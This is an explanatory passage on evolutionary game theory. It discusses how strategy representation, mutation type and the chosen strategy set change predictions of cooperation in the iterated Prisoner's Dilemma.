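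How serious this problem is depends on how players represent strategies. A finite-state machine can implement the same all-or-none rule with only six internal states by counting consecutive rounds in which the two players' moves match. There are about 1.4 × 10^11 ways to fill in the rules of a six-state machine, many of which produce identical behaviour. Mutations like those in García and van Veelen's simulations could also build the machine one state at a time, though selection would not necessarily favour the intermediate steps.

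The type of mutation affects the results even among memory-one strategies. Nowak describes an earlier comparison by García and Traulsen, in which populations of deterministic memory-one strategies cooperated less when each mutation changed a single response than when it could produce any strategy with equal probability. Stewart and Plotkin likewise found that small mutations made mutual cooperation harder to evolve, although more kinds of outcome became robust.

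García and Traulsen (2025) warn in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the researcher's choice of strategies can have a similar effect. They simulated 20 players who could use only ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat, then added every other deterministic rule based on the opponent's last move. The three-strategy model overestimated cooperation. Two of its three strategies cooperate with their own kind, so without selection the population would cooperate about 67% of the time. With the full set of eight strategies, which counts rules with different opening moves separately, it would cooperate exactly 50% of the time.

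The added strategies can also become common. One that cooperates once and then always defects can be about as abundant as ALLD. Under very strong selection, tit-for-tat and ALLD were again the most common strategies. García and Traulsen accept small models but recommend checking them against a complete set of equally complex strategies. For longer memories, this set soon becomes too large, so they suggest simulations that don't fix memory length in advance.

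On question (c), evolution among memory-one strategies does not reliably predict evolution in a larger strategy space. It predicts well for the Prisoner's Dilemma in Nowak's large populations, where mutation is frequent and players can use intermediate probabilities, because a second round of memory changes little there. In Stewart and Plotkin's small populations, or when Nowak allows only nearly deterministic strategies, a model limited to one round of memory would predict far too little cooperation.
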